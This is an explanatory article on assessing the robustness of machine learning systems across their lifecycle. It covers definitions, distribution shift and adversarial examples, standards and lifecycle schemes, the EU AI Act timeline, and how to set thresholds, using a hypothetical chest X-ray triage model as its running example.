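# Assessing the robustness of AI systems, from business understanding to continuous monitoring

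## What an AI robustness assessment is

A robustness assessment examines whether an AI system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Organisations carry one out before releasing a system and repeat parts of it while the system is in use. Robustness assessment matters mostly for machine learning, where a training procedure derives the system's rules from examples instead of developers writing them. These systems often perform very well on test data that resemble their training data, but much worse in actual use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, describes a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because clinics had taken them in poor light.

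In an invented example, a hospital group wants a model that flags chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads those first. The group takes 500 chest X-rays a day, and 2% of them show a collapsed lung. Fixed scanners produce 70% of the images and portable ones the other 30%.

### Robustness to what

Engineers used the idea of robustness long before machine learning. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, gives the standard definition as the degree to which a system functions correctly given invalid inputs or stressful conditions. This definition fits the hospital's problem badly because a grainy X-ray from a portable scanner is a valid input, and the model should still read it.

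The current definition for AI, in a draft standard on testing neural networks from the international standards body ISO (2025), goes to the other extreme and defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, and the same draft requires organisations to document the intended domain of use and the changes they have in mind. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, so an assessor has to settle "robustness of what" (which aspect of performance must hold steady) and "robustness to what" (which changes it must withstand). They also point out that the European Union's AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but supplies no metrics or thresholds.

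So a usable definition has to leave room for the particulars. Robustness is the ability of a system to keep its behaviour acceptable when inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. Freiesleben and Grote put the same idea as a formula. Let T be the thing that should stay stable, M the thing that changes, D the range of changes under consideration and α the tolerance. Then T is robust to M if, for every m in D,

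d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

where do(M) = m means that someone sets M to the value m, and d measures how far T moves as a result. Widen D or shrink α and the same system may stop being robust.

A robustness claim puts this into words that a tester can act on. Following Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, it names the system, the behaviour that the system must keep, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. Here is one for an image classifier, with invented figures:

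> Version 2.1 of the classifier correctly labels at least 90% of test images from its application domain when a tester adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The system is version 2.1, the behaviour is correct labelling, and the criterion is 90%. The conditions are the noise and the application domain. The noise is a random number drawn from a bell curve separately for each pixel, and it looks like film grain. The application domain is the set of inputs and circumstances in which the system should work, described in enough detail for someone to draw test samples from it.

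A small difference in the criterion can change whether a system passes. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 97% on clean images to 91% on noisy ones passes a floor of 90% but fails a rule that accuracy may drop by no more than five percentage points. A classifier that goes from 88% to 87% fails the floor but passes the rule. ISO's draft therefore requires the threshold and its justification before the assessment begins. A minimum performance requirement is a threshold that a measured property must be shown to exceed before anyone accepts the system. For the hospital's model, that property would probably be sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system flags, rather than overall accuracy.

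A system that meets the noise claim may still fail under blur, fog, a different scanner, or even noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so each of these needs its own evidence.

### Natural and deliberate change

Some changes arise in ordinary use, as when sensors age, a clinic buys new equipment, the light is bad, or the patients are older than they used to be. Many of these are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data used to train or test it. Distribution shift can lower accuracy even when each input is of a familiar kind and no harder than before. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women but used by speakers who are 80% male. If it correctly transcribes 85% of men's utterances and 95% of women's (figures added here for illustration), its accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

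Other changes are made by an attacker. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make the model err. In *A.I. Robustness* (2024), a survey of the field, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues describe it as an input that is very close to a valid one, by some measure of distance, but gets a different output. It can be a physical object, such as a stop sign with a small sticker that can make a model read it as a speed limit sign. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, giving the finished model a weakness that tests on ordinary images may never reveal.

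The distinction matters because random testing suits only accidents. Suppose one in a million noisy variants of an image makes a model fail. A tester who tries 10,000 random variants has about a 1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately, often using the model's own outputs. Good results under natural noise are therefore weak evidence about attacks. Not every system needs both kinds of evidence. Freiesleben and Grote note that attacks are a central worry for self-driving cars but irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

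Some cases fall in between. When a bank uses a model to grant loans, applicants learn what improves their chances and adjust their behaviour. Using the model has then changed the data it receives, even though nobody has broken into the system.

### One input or the whole domain

Local robustness concerns a single input and its close neighbours. In its guide to the AI Act's robustness requirements, the Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA (2025) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier correctly labels "car". The label must stay the same when someone rotates the image by 5 degrees. This kind of check is easy to specify, but its guarantee covers only that photograph. Global robustness concerns the system's behaviour over the whole domain, and AESIA describes global properties as guarantees that hold for all possible inputs within a valid range. It wants providers of high-risk systems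 to verify both local and global robustness.

On one natural reading, none of that is achievable. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) considers a classifier of handwritten digits and asks for a fixed safety margin ε, which means that whenever the model labels a realistic image "2", it must also label "2" every realistic image less than ε away. An image that the model labels "2" can be morphed into one that it labels differently through a series of realistic images, in steps shorter than ε. Since the first image is labelled "2", the margin requires the same label for each image after it, including the last, which contradicts the label the model gave that image. A model with the same margin everywhere must therefore label either every realistic image "2" or none of them.

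The argument assumes that such a morph exists between any two realistic images, which Hornischer finds plausible but does not defend at length. His main theorem drops this assumption and relies on other principles. He considers letting the margin vary from input to input but judges that too weak, and he finds a probabilistic notion a promising start. A global claim about a classifier should therefore usually state the share of inputs it covers, for instance that for 95% of images from the application domain, no rotation of up to 5 degrees changes the label. Guarantees without exceptions remain possible for other kinds of property, such as a limit on the dose that an insulin pump delivers.

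### Neighbouring properties

Five other properties overlap with robustness, and a robust system can lack any of them.

Security is protection against people who try to alter a system's behaviour or extract information from it. Resistance to adversarial examples is part of both security and robustness, whereas a stolen password file is a security failure that does not affect the model's robustness. Safety means that the system's behaviour does not cause or contribute to harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient, since an agent can perform competently in all conditions while pursuing an objective that nobody intended. Similarly, the hospital's model could detect collapsed lungs despite any amount of noise and still fail to help patients because its alerts go to a queue that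 nobody reads.

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in outcomes between people or groups. It matters for robustness because a change can hurt one group far more than another while barely affecting the average. If blur affects only the portable scanners, most of the errors fall on patients who are too ill to leave their beds. Privacy is the protection of personal information against unauthorised access, disclosure or inference. It can conflict with efforts to assess and improve robustness. The most realistic test of the X-ray model uses images of real patients, and Owotogbe and colleagues list privacy among the properties that improving robustness may compromise. *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (Scaramuzza, 2025) describes accountability as clear responsibility for a system's behaviour, the possibility of auditing it, and recourse when it fails. Without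 accountability, a failed robustness check may lead to no action because nobody is responsible for acting on it.

### Testing, assessment, approval, audit and certification

A robustness assessment involves choosing which claims about a system to check, planning the tests, interpreting the results and judging whether the claims hold. Testing is only one part of this, though people use the terms loosely. For example, engineers are testing a model when they add noise to a set of X-rays and count how many collapsed lungs it still flags.

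Even after a good assessment, the model needs approval before a hospital can use it. Approval is the recorded decision to accept, restrict or reject a system based on its evaluation results, made by people with the authority to do so. They might, for example, allow the model only on fixed scanners. By accepting the model, they also accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all planned measures are in place.

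An audit is a structured judgement of whether the evidence supports a claim, within a stated scope and against stated criteria. Test results are one kind of evidence among several, and an auditor may spend more time on logs, data records and documentation than on the model. Certification ends in a document in which some body attests that the system meets a set of requirements, so its worth depends on the body and the requirements. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, present the certification scheme of the inspection company TÜV Austria and are frank about its status: it is neither an accredited scheme nor the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires. (The phrase "certified robustness" in technical papers has nothing to do with such documents. It means a mathematical guarantee that a model's output stays the same within a certain range around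 an input.)

Verification checks that the system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that it serves its intended use. The X-ray model could pass verification but fail validation because the requirements left out the portable scanners. Machine learning engineers also use the term "validation data" in a different sense, to mean data for tuning a model during development. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, such as a company selling the X-ray model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as the hospital group. The distinction matters because the provider knows how the model was developed, while the deployer sees how it fails in use.

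### Why learned behaviour defeats ordinary software assessment

A program might calculate a drug dose as 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 1,000 milligrams. That rule is the specification, so a tester can work out the right dose for any patient by hand. The tester can also see from the code that there are only two cases, below and above about 66.7 kilograms. Testing a few weights on either side, plus invalid inputs such as a negative weight, covers the program well. If the program passes these tests today, it will pass them next year unless someone edits it.

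None of this applies to the X-ray model, because no one can specify in terms of pixels what a collapsed lung looks like. Images labelled by radiologists supply that part of the specification, so anything else in those images can become part of it too. Freiesleben and Grote cite a pneumonia model that performed well partly because of hooks visible at the edges of the X-rays. They also imagine a model that relies on clinicians' handwritten notes on the images, which would be missing in use. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model is trained on information it would not have in use, and it inflates test results. Both problems can occur even when the training code has no errors.

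There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The dose calculator has a great many possible inputs too, but a tester can treat whole ranges of them as one case. That isn't safe with a learned model, which may treat two similar images differently, as adversarial examples show. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adds that testers lack a reliable criterion for when they have tested enough. Even a single test can take a lot of work, because somebody must know the right answer. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and for the X-ray model it means a radiologist must spend time providing the answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also points out that testers can no longer assume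 the same input always produces the same output. This is a serious problem for chatbots, but much less so for an image classifier, which normally gives the same image the same score.

Finally, an assessment result can become outdated. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) observes that a system with correct code can still fail quality checks because its data or model has degraded. Freiesleben and Grote describe how this could happen to a model that uses data from 2020 to predict COVID-19 from symptoms. In 2020, a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of the disease, but by the end of 2022 the virus had mutated several times and both symptoms had become less common among infected people. An accuracy figure from 2020 would no longer describe the model's performance, even though its code had not changed.

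## Which phases of ordinary system assessment change for AI

Ordinary system assessment follows the order in which engineers build and run a system. They set requirements, then design, implement, verify, validate, release and operate the system, and auditors may examine the records along the way. Engineers often draw the steps before release as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to finished code, and the right arm runs back up through tests, each checking the work at the same height on the left. For example, a module's test checks that module's design, and the acceptance test at the top checks the original requirements.

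For a learned model, this pairing doesn't hold near the bottom of the V. Training sets a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody writes a design stating what those numbers should be, so a tester has nothing to compare them with. The pairing still holds at the top of the V, because the hospital group can write down what it needs from its X-ray model and check whether the model provides it.

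The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024) is the Indian edition of ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard that goes through the whole life cycle and marks what changes. It covers 33 processes of three types. Going by the wording of its clauses, they fall out as follows:

- Six are generic, meaning identical to the same process in the general standards for systems and software engineering: life cycle model management, infrastructure management, architecture definition, design definition, system analysis and integration.
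- Three are AI-specific, with no direct basis in those standards: knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation.
- Another 23 are modified, among them requirements, implementation, verification, validation and operation.

Measurement is a borderline case because the standard keeps the ordinary process but adds a short passage on measuring quantities such as the probability of a wrong output.

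Processes labelled "modified" change to very different degrees. For portfolio management, the change is little more than a reminder that AI projects need specialists and time for experiments. Verification needs a different kind of evidence, even though the standard adds no new activities there. An annex to the same standard gives a much lower count. It compares the ordinary processes with a published collection of AI use cases and finds AI-specific aspects in only seven of 30. The number of phases that change therefore depends on how one counts, even within one standard.

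### From requirements to audit

Requirements need extending because a learned model cannot reasonably be expected to always give the right answer. Like a robustness claim, a requirement needs a pass mark and the conditions under which it applies. ISO/IEC 5338 gives the example of a model that can tell a cat from a dog in 90% of cases, in daytime photographs that show the entire animal. Requirements may also have to cover how much the system decides on its own, how fair its results must be by a chosen metric, and which attacks it must withstand. The standard treats it as normal for developers to revise these requirements after trying a prototype. This is reasonable while they are still learning what is feasible, but the thresholds have to be final before the assessment begins.

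The design phase mostly carries over to AI systems. Ordinary design questions include how an alert reaches the radiologist's worklist and what happens when the server is down. Design is generic in the standard partly because the choice of learning algorithm falls under implementation. If that choice were counted as design, design would change too.

Implementing an AI system still involves ordinary programming, but developers also choose an algorithm, train the model and tune it. They do this by experiment, so managers can't measure progress by counting lines of code. The main consequence for an assessor is that the reasons for choosing the final model come from a series of trials, and nobody can establish those reasons later if the developers kept no record of the trials.

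Data work has no real counterpart in ordinary assessment, because ordinary programs do not learn their behaviour from examples. The standard describes a model that learned to recognise wolves. All the wolf pictures were from winter, so the model could do well just by detecting snow. Test photographs from a different source might have revealed this.

Verification has the same purpose for AI systems but needs different evidence. Reviewers can still read the training scripts and data preparation code, as ISO/IEC 5338 calls for. They cannot usefully read the model's weights, so the main evidence is statistical. Testers run the model on examples with known answers and measure how often it is right. One of the standard's use cases concerns a model that marks regions of wind turbine blades for manual inspection. Its example of a condition for deployment is a blind test in which the marked regions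 contain at least 95% of the defects and make up no more than 20% of the product. Both limits are needed because a model could meet the first by marking the whole blade and the second by marking nothing.

Validation, which checks that a system serves its purpose, also remains, and stakeholders ratify the result as they would for any other system. But there is little guidance on how to do it for AI. The annex on use cases contains no examples of validation, though the people who described their projects may simply have left it out. The standard's additions cover proof-of-concept projects and monitoring after release, and the passage on monitoring appears almost unchanged under release and operation as well. Validation has therefore become hard to separate from monitoring a system in use.

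At release, an assessor has to check whether the model going into service is still the one that passed the tests. Developers often convert a model to another format for the equipment it will run on, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it fits on a small chip. The converted model may give different outputs for some inputs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this in its W-shaped learning assurance process, which extends the V-model for components that learn from data. Developers set requirements for the learned component, manage its data, train the model and verify it. They then implement it for the target hardware and verify it again. If the provider of the X-ray model tested it on a large server and then put a compressed version inside portable scanners, an assessor could not tell from the server results alone how well the compressed version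 works.

The operation phase needs a larger addition. Operators of ordinary software monitor whether it is running, how fast it responds and whether it reports errors. The X-ray model could pass all those checks while missing more and more collapsed lungs. ISO/IEC 5338 therefore makes continuous validation a separate process for checking whether inputs still resemble the training data and whether outputs are still right. An example life cycle in an earlier ISO standard reserved this stage for systems that keep learning in use. ISO/IEC 5338 extends it to fixed models, since the conditions they operate in can change too. Two identical copies of a system that keeps learning may later behave differently, so an assessor can no longer tell from the version number which behaviour the tests covered.

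The retirement phase also changes for AI. Ordinary disposal covers the system, but the standard extends it to the data, which may pose security or privacy risks long after people stop using the model.

Auditing, which is not one of the 33 processes, still involves comparing evidence with a claim, but it needs more records for AI. For safety-related AI systems, the standard requires an audit trail that includes the origin of the data, the checks on data sources, the risk analysis and the decisions taken. An organisation can build this trail by storing each past output with a reference to the model that produced it and a record of how developers created that model. It has to plan this during development because it cannot reconstruct most of the trail afterwards.

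### How current schemes divide the work

Many machine learning teams work in a different tradition, which comes from data mining. CRISP-DM, a long-established process model for data mining projects, has six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. Its extension for machine learning, CRISP-ML(Q), also has six. It merges business understanding with data understanding, because a project's feasibility often depends on the available data, and adds a final phase for monitoring and maintenance, because a model may degrade as its environment changes. It also pairs the tasks in each phase with quality assurance methods for the risks that arise there.

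The merger makes sense for the hospital group. If its archive contains hardly any portable-scanner images of collapsed lungs, the group can set a required sensitivity for those scanners, but nobody will be able to show that the model meets it. It is better to discover this before signing a contract than during evaluation.

*The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has seven phases: planning and design, data collection and management, model building and tuning, verification and validation, deployment, operations and monitoring, and real-world performance evaluation. Risk management and cybersecurity run through all seven. Fairness appears by name under planning, and bias mitigation and privacy appear under data, but none of the three appears under verification and validation. The FDA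 presents these entries as things to consider, so it probably never meant the list to be a checklist. Someone who used it as one could plan for fairness and never measure it.

The Australian government's AI technical standard for its own agencies has eight stages: design, data, train, evaluate, integrate, deploy, monitor and decommission. Neither CRISP-ML(Q) nor the FDA's list has a separate stage for decommissioning. That stage matters when a hospital stops using a model but still holds thousands of patient images from testing it.

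*Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026), from the German car industry's association (VDA), organises its assessment around approval. A company first determines the risk class of its project and then works through questions arranged by process phase. The volume is a non-binding recommendation for AI used in quality management, such as optical inspection of parts, and does not cover AI in vehicle functions. Even if its phases suit a camera on an assembly line, they may not suit a braking system or an X-ray model.

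Carmakers and their suppliers face a similar variety in development processes. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) compares the classical V-model, an adapted V-model from the automated-driving research project VVM, the safety process of the robotaxi company Waymo, and Tesla's "data engine". Each has its own area of application, but the paper finds no general process for complex systems with AI components, so it proposes an extended V-model. There is still no single list of phases that everyone has agreed on.

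CRISP-ML(Q), ISO/IEC 5338, the FDA's list and the Australian standard nevertheless all treat data as a separate body of work and include evaluation of the model before release and continued checks afterwards. They differ mainly in where they divide the phases. For example, the FDA separates monitoring from real-world performance evaluation, while the Australian standard has a single monitoring stage.

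Such boundaries can matter when different organisations handle different phases. Suppose the provider of the X-ray model counts a test on the hospital's own portable-scanner images as part of deployment, which it leaves to the hospital. The hospital counts the same test as part of validation, which it believes the provider has finished. Nobody runs the test, even though both organisations have a complete list of phases. An organisation can reasonably choose any of these lists, but it should assign every task to a named party.

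The table below uses seven phases and gives a typical task for each of the five properties that overlap with robustness.

| Phase | Security | Safety | Fairness | Privacy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | List likely attacks | Identify possible harms | Choose groups and metric | Check lawful use of data | Name the decision-makers |
| Data management | Look for poisoned data | Include dangerous cases | Check balance between groups | Remove or protect identities | Record where data came from |
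| Model building | Protect code and weights | Add fixed operating limits | Compare candidates by group | Limit memorised personal data | Document experiments |
| Evaluation | Simulate attacks | Test hazardous conditions | Compare errors by group | Try to extract training data | Keep results reproducible |
| Approval | Judge remaining weaknesses | Accept, restrict or reject | Justify remaining gaps | Confirm data safeguards | Sign and date the decision |
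| Monitoring | Watch for new attacks | Report incidents | Track groups over time | Limit personal data in logs | Link outputs to model versions |
| Audit | Check the attack evidence | Trace harms to tests | Recheck group results | Inspect access records | Confirm who approved what |

Some of these tasks conflict with each other. Storing every X-ray next to the model's output would make a later audit much easier but would also create another collection of patient data to protect. Comparing errors by group raises a similar problem, because it requires knowing which group each patient belongs to.

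### The law and the standards in December 2026

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout their life cycle, so a test before release is not enough. The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans for this. Security measures must address, where appropriate, data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

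These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date depends on why the Act classes a system as high-risk:

- Systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, must comply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026.
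- Systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products under Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

The X-ray model would probably fall under the 2028 date, because Annex I includes the EU's law on medical devices. Even then, Article 15 might not apply to it in full. The amendment allows the European Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already offers equal or better protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. A high-risk system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

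If a provider lawfully puts the first unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same type are exempt until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may discourage providers from retraining a model whose performance has declined, because retraining could count as a significant change.

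A provider could show compliance most easily by following a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed under the Act to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one that August. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they had by then published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

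The published standard, EN 18286, covers how a provider organises its work, so a company could follow all of it and still not know how much noise its model should tolerate. prEN 18229-2, which addresses robustness directly, is among the drafts still in development.

In the meantime, assessors can use ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of the methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in 2025. Following the series may produce good evidence, but it does not give a presumption of conformity, because the series is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

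## Setting requirements in the business understanding phase

Neither the AI Act nor a harmonised standard limits how many collapsed lungs a model may miss, so the hospital group and its provider have to set that limit themselves, preferably before training the model. They first decide whether the task needs AI and what the model should predict. They then describe the application domain and analyse the possible harms, including those from foreseeable misuse. The severity of these harms determines how thorough the assessment must be. Finally, they turn each harm into a claim with a threshold and assign each claim an owner.

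### Whether to use AI, and what to predict

Schweighofer and colleagues list mistakes they have seen in their audits. Mistakes at this stage include setting an unrealistic goal, having an unclear business case, and using AI for a task that a simple set of expert-written rules could have handled. Such rules are easier to test, as with the dose calculator. The VDA expects every project, even a low-risk one, to have a realistic goal with measurable targets. A company may state these as a formula, through example data or in words, for instance as a catalogue of scenarios.

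Written rules are not an option for the X-rays, so a learned model is a reasonable choice. The hospital group should still compare the model with something simpler, such as reading all portable-scanner images first because those patients tend to be sicker. That would put 150 images ahead of the other 350 and cost almost nothing. The group should also find out how long images wait now. If radiologists already read every X-ray within ten minutes, even a perfect model would save very little time.

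Next comes the choice of target, and a mistake here can survive every later test. A well-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared its scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. (Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, now assign the study to students of data science.)

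Cost understated Black patients' need for care, although it seemed a sensible measure because sicker patients generally receive more care. Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care, and their care cost on average $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

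A tester who checked the algorithm against its own target, cost, would have found little wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so a given score meant roughly the same cost in both groups. More training data or tests with noisy inputs would not have helped, because the algorithm did its stated task well. It never used race as an input, so removing race could not have reduced the bias. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

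The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with health, which was what the health systems cared about. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The hospital group could make a similar mistake by counting an X-ray as positive only if the patient later received a chest drain. The model would then learn to predict which patients doctors treat. If doctors tend to miss collapsed lungs on poor portable images, the model would learn to miss them too, and it would still look accurate in any test that used the same labels.

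### Describing the application domain

A threshold means little until everyone knows which inputs it applies to. Schweighofer and colleagues define an application domain in three parts, which the hospital group could fill in like this:

- How the data arise, and in what setting. The images come from the routine care of adults at the group's own sites, with 70% from fixed scanners and 30% from portable ones.
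- The technical conditions that an input must meet. These could include the permitted scanner models, a minimum resolution and a view of both lungs in full.
- The sampling strategy, which explains how to draw independent test samples from the domain. The group could take all images from randomly chosen days and then add further portable images to have enough of them.

An informed person can use the setting and the technical conditions to decide whether the system suits a given image. Interpreting a performance figure or repeating the test requires knowing the sampling strategy.

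Schweighofer and colleagues show why with a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. In production, 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. Suppose that testers draw parts at random and the system classifies 80% of them correctly. It may have classified every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the testers draw equal numbers of each colour, the same 80% guarantees more. Even if the system is perfect on blue parts, its accuracy r on red parts must satisfy

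0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × r = 0.8

which gives r = 0.6, so it gets at least 60% of the red parts right.

However, equal sampling can misrepresent accuracy in production. A system with 100% accuracy on blue parts and 60% on red ones would score 80% on an equally sampled test set, but it would be correct on 92% of the parts in production (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6). Schweighofer and colleagues add that a very rare colour may not deserve so much weight. The simplest solution is often to set a separate minimum accuracy for each group that matters and to weight the overall figure by each group's share in actual use.

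The hospital has the same problem with its portable scanners. If collapsed lungs are equally common in scans from both kinds of scanner, 30% of the cases come from portable ones. A model that found every case from the fixed scanners but only two thirds of those from the portable ones would still have an overall sensitivity of 0.90 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3).

Domain descriptions can also be incomplete. Schweighofer and colleagues have seen systems intended for use all over Europe that developers trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Other descriptions left out the equipment that recorded the data, as a description of the X-ray model's domain would if it didn't mention scanner types.

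### Harms, misuse and the depth of assessment

The hospital group then works out what happens when the model is wrong. If the model misses a collapsed lung, flagged images move ahead of that patient's image, so the patient may wait longer than without the model. A false alarm delays other patients, some of whom may have an urgent problem that the model does not look for.

The same analysis should include foreseeable misuse. A tired doctor might treat an unflagged image as normal, or a clinic might run the model on children. For projects of moderate or high risk, the VDA wants companies to consider such misuse and how the system's outputs influence other processes and decisions.

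A questionnaire can help, but its answers may rank harm from only one party's point of view. In Deutsche Telekom's *Whitepaper on Robust AI Assessment* (2021), the most heavily weighted question about risk is about the worst outcome a wrong decision could cause. The most severe answer is an event that forces the company to change its goals or strategy in the short term. A patient could die of an overlooked collapsed lung without affecting the hospital's strategy, so a hospital would have to rewrite the answers in terms of harm to patients.

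*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for the Council of Europe, starts from the people affected. In its preliminary risk analysis, a project team answers questions about the system's context and its possible effects on people's rights. The answers automatically produce a report with specific actions for the team and a provisional risk level. The risk level helps the team decide how much risk management and stakeholder involvement would be proportionate.

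The VDA uses a simpler method. A company rates its project as low, moderate or high risk in seven groups: AI regulation, data protection, bias and fairness, transparency, financial risk, reputational risk, and product characteristics such as functional safety and cybersecurity. The highest rating becomes the project's overall class. Even a low-risk project needs defined roles and a check of the legal requirements. Moderate-risk and high-risk projects also need documented tests of robustness and unusual cases. Only high-risk projects need a bias analysis of the data and version control for datasets, although the VDA recommends that companies consider the stricter requirements whatever the project's class.

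Averaging the ratings instead can hide a serious risk. The VDA gives the example of a project with one high rating, two moderate and four low. The VDA's rule makes this project high-risk, but if low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, the average is 11/7, or about 1.6, which rounds to moderate. Suppose the project got its high rating because the system inspects brake parts. Low reputational or financial risk would not make a faulty brake any safer. A company could also lower its average by adding questions to which it knows the answer is "low".

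Deutsche Telekom's scheme shows how little a severe risk can add to a total. It calculates the robustness a system needs, on a scale from 0 to 5, from weighted answers to 11 questions. The worst-case question has a weight of 0.167, its most severe answer counts double, and a conversion factor of 3.59 scales the result. A system with the most severe worst case and zeros everywhere else would therefore need a robustness score of only about 1.2 (0.167 × 2 × 3.59).

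The scheme calculates a system's actual robustness as the average of three scores, for the surrounding process, the model and the data. In an invented example, Deutsche Telekom passes a system that scores 3.27 when it needs 3.24. Scores of 5, 4.8 and 0 would produce the same average, so a system could pass with a score of 0 for its data. Such extreme combinations may be rare in practice. The company tried the scheme on 12 internal projects and found no unexpected discrepancies.

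Letting the highest rating decide also has a weakness, because one poorly defined group of criteria can put almost every system in the top class. Under transparency, the VDA gives a high rating to systems that are largely black boxes and whose important decisions nobody can trace. On a strict reading, this includes most deep neural networks, even some with trivial consequences. If nearly every project is rated high-risk, the classes no longer help a company decide where to focus its effort.

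The VDA's rule is still better than averaging for setting the depth of an assessment, because it errs by requiring unnecessary work rather than by overlooking dangers, as averaging does. An average might be useful later for ranking projects within the same class. The X-ray model would belong in the high class on regulatory grounds alone, since it is probably a high-risk system under the AI Act.

### Choosing thresholds

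Schweighofer and colleagues derive their first thresholds from the business case and the law, then refine them through the risk analysis. Some requirements, such as whether a person can intervene in time, are hard to express as a number and need a qualitative judgement. For the rest, someone has to translate a harm into a threshold such as 0.90, and the main options are to start from the cost of each error, present human performance, or what is technically achievable.

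Of the hospital's 500 daily X-rays, 10 show a collapsed lung and 490 do not. Let s be the model's sensitivity and f the share of the 490 that it flags by mistake. The expected cost of its errors per day is then

10 × (1 − s) × C(miss) + 490 × f × C(false alarm)

where each C is the cost of one such error. With s = 0.90 and f = 0.10, the model misses one case a day and raises 49 false alarms. Suppose that the provider could increase s to 0.95 by letting f rise to 0.15. The model would find one more case every two days, at the price of about 25 more false alarms every day. This is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Radiologists may well think that it is, in which case 0.90 is too low.

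The calculation cannot settle that question, but it makes clear what people disagree about. PANELFIT's *Business understanding*, a guide with a checklist for this phase, also instructs organisations to set acceptable limits for both kinds of error and then weigh up the system's usefulness. The formula is limited because there is no agreed value for an hour's delay, and the burden of a false alarm may not be constant. Radiologists might cope with 49 a day, but start to ignore all the flags if there were 200.

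People readily accept current human performance as a threshold, since it seems fair to ask that a new system do no worse than the staff. But it is easy to choose the wrong comparison. The X-ray model only changes the order in which radiologists read the images, so the right baseline is how long an image showing a collapsed lung now waits to be read. Even when a system does replace people, an equal error rate may not be good enough, because one model can repeat the same mistake at every site, while different people tend to make different mistakes.

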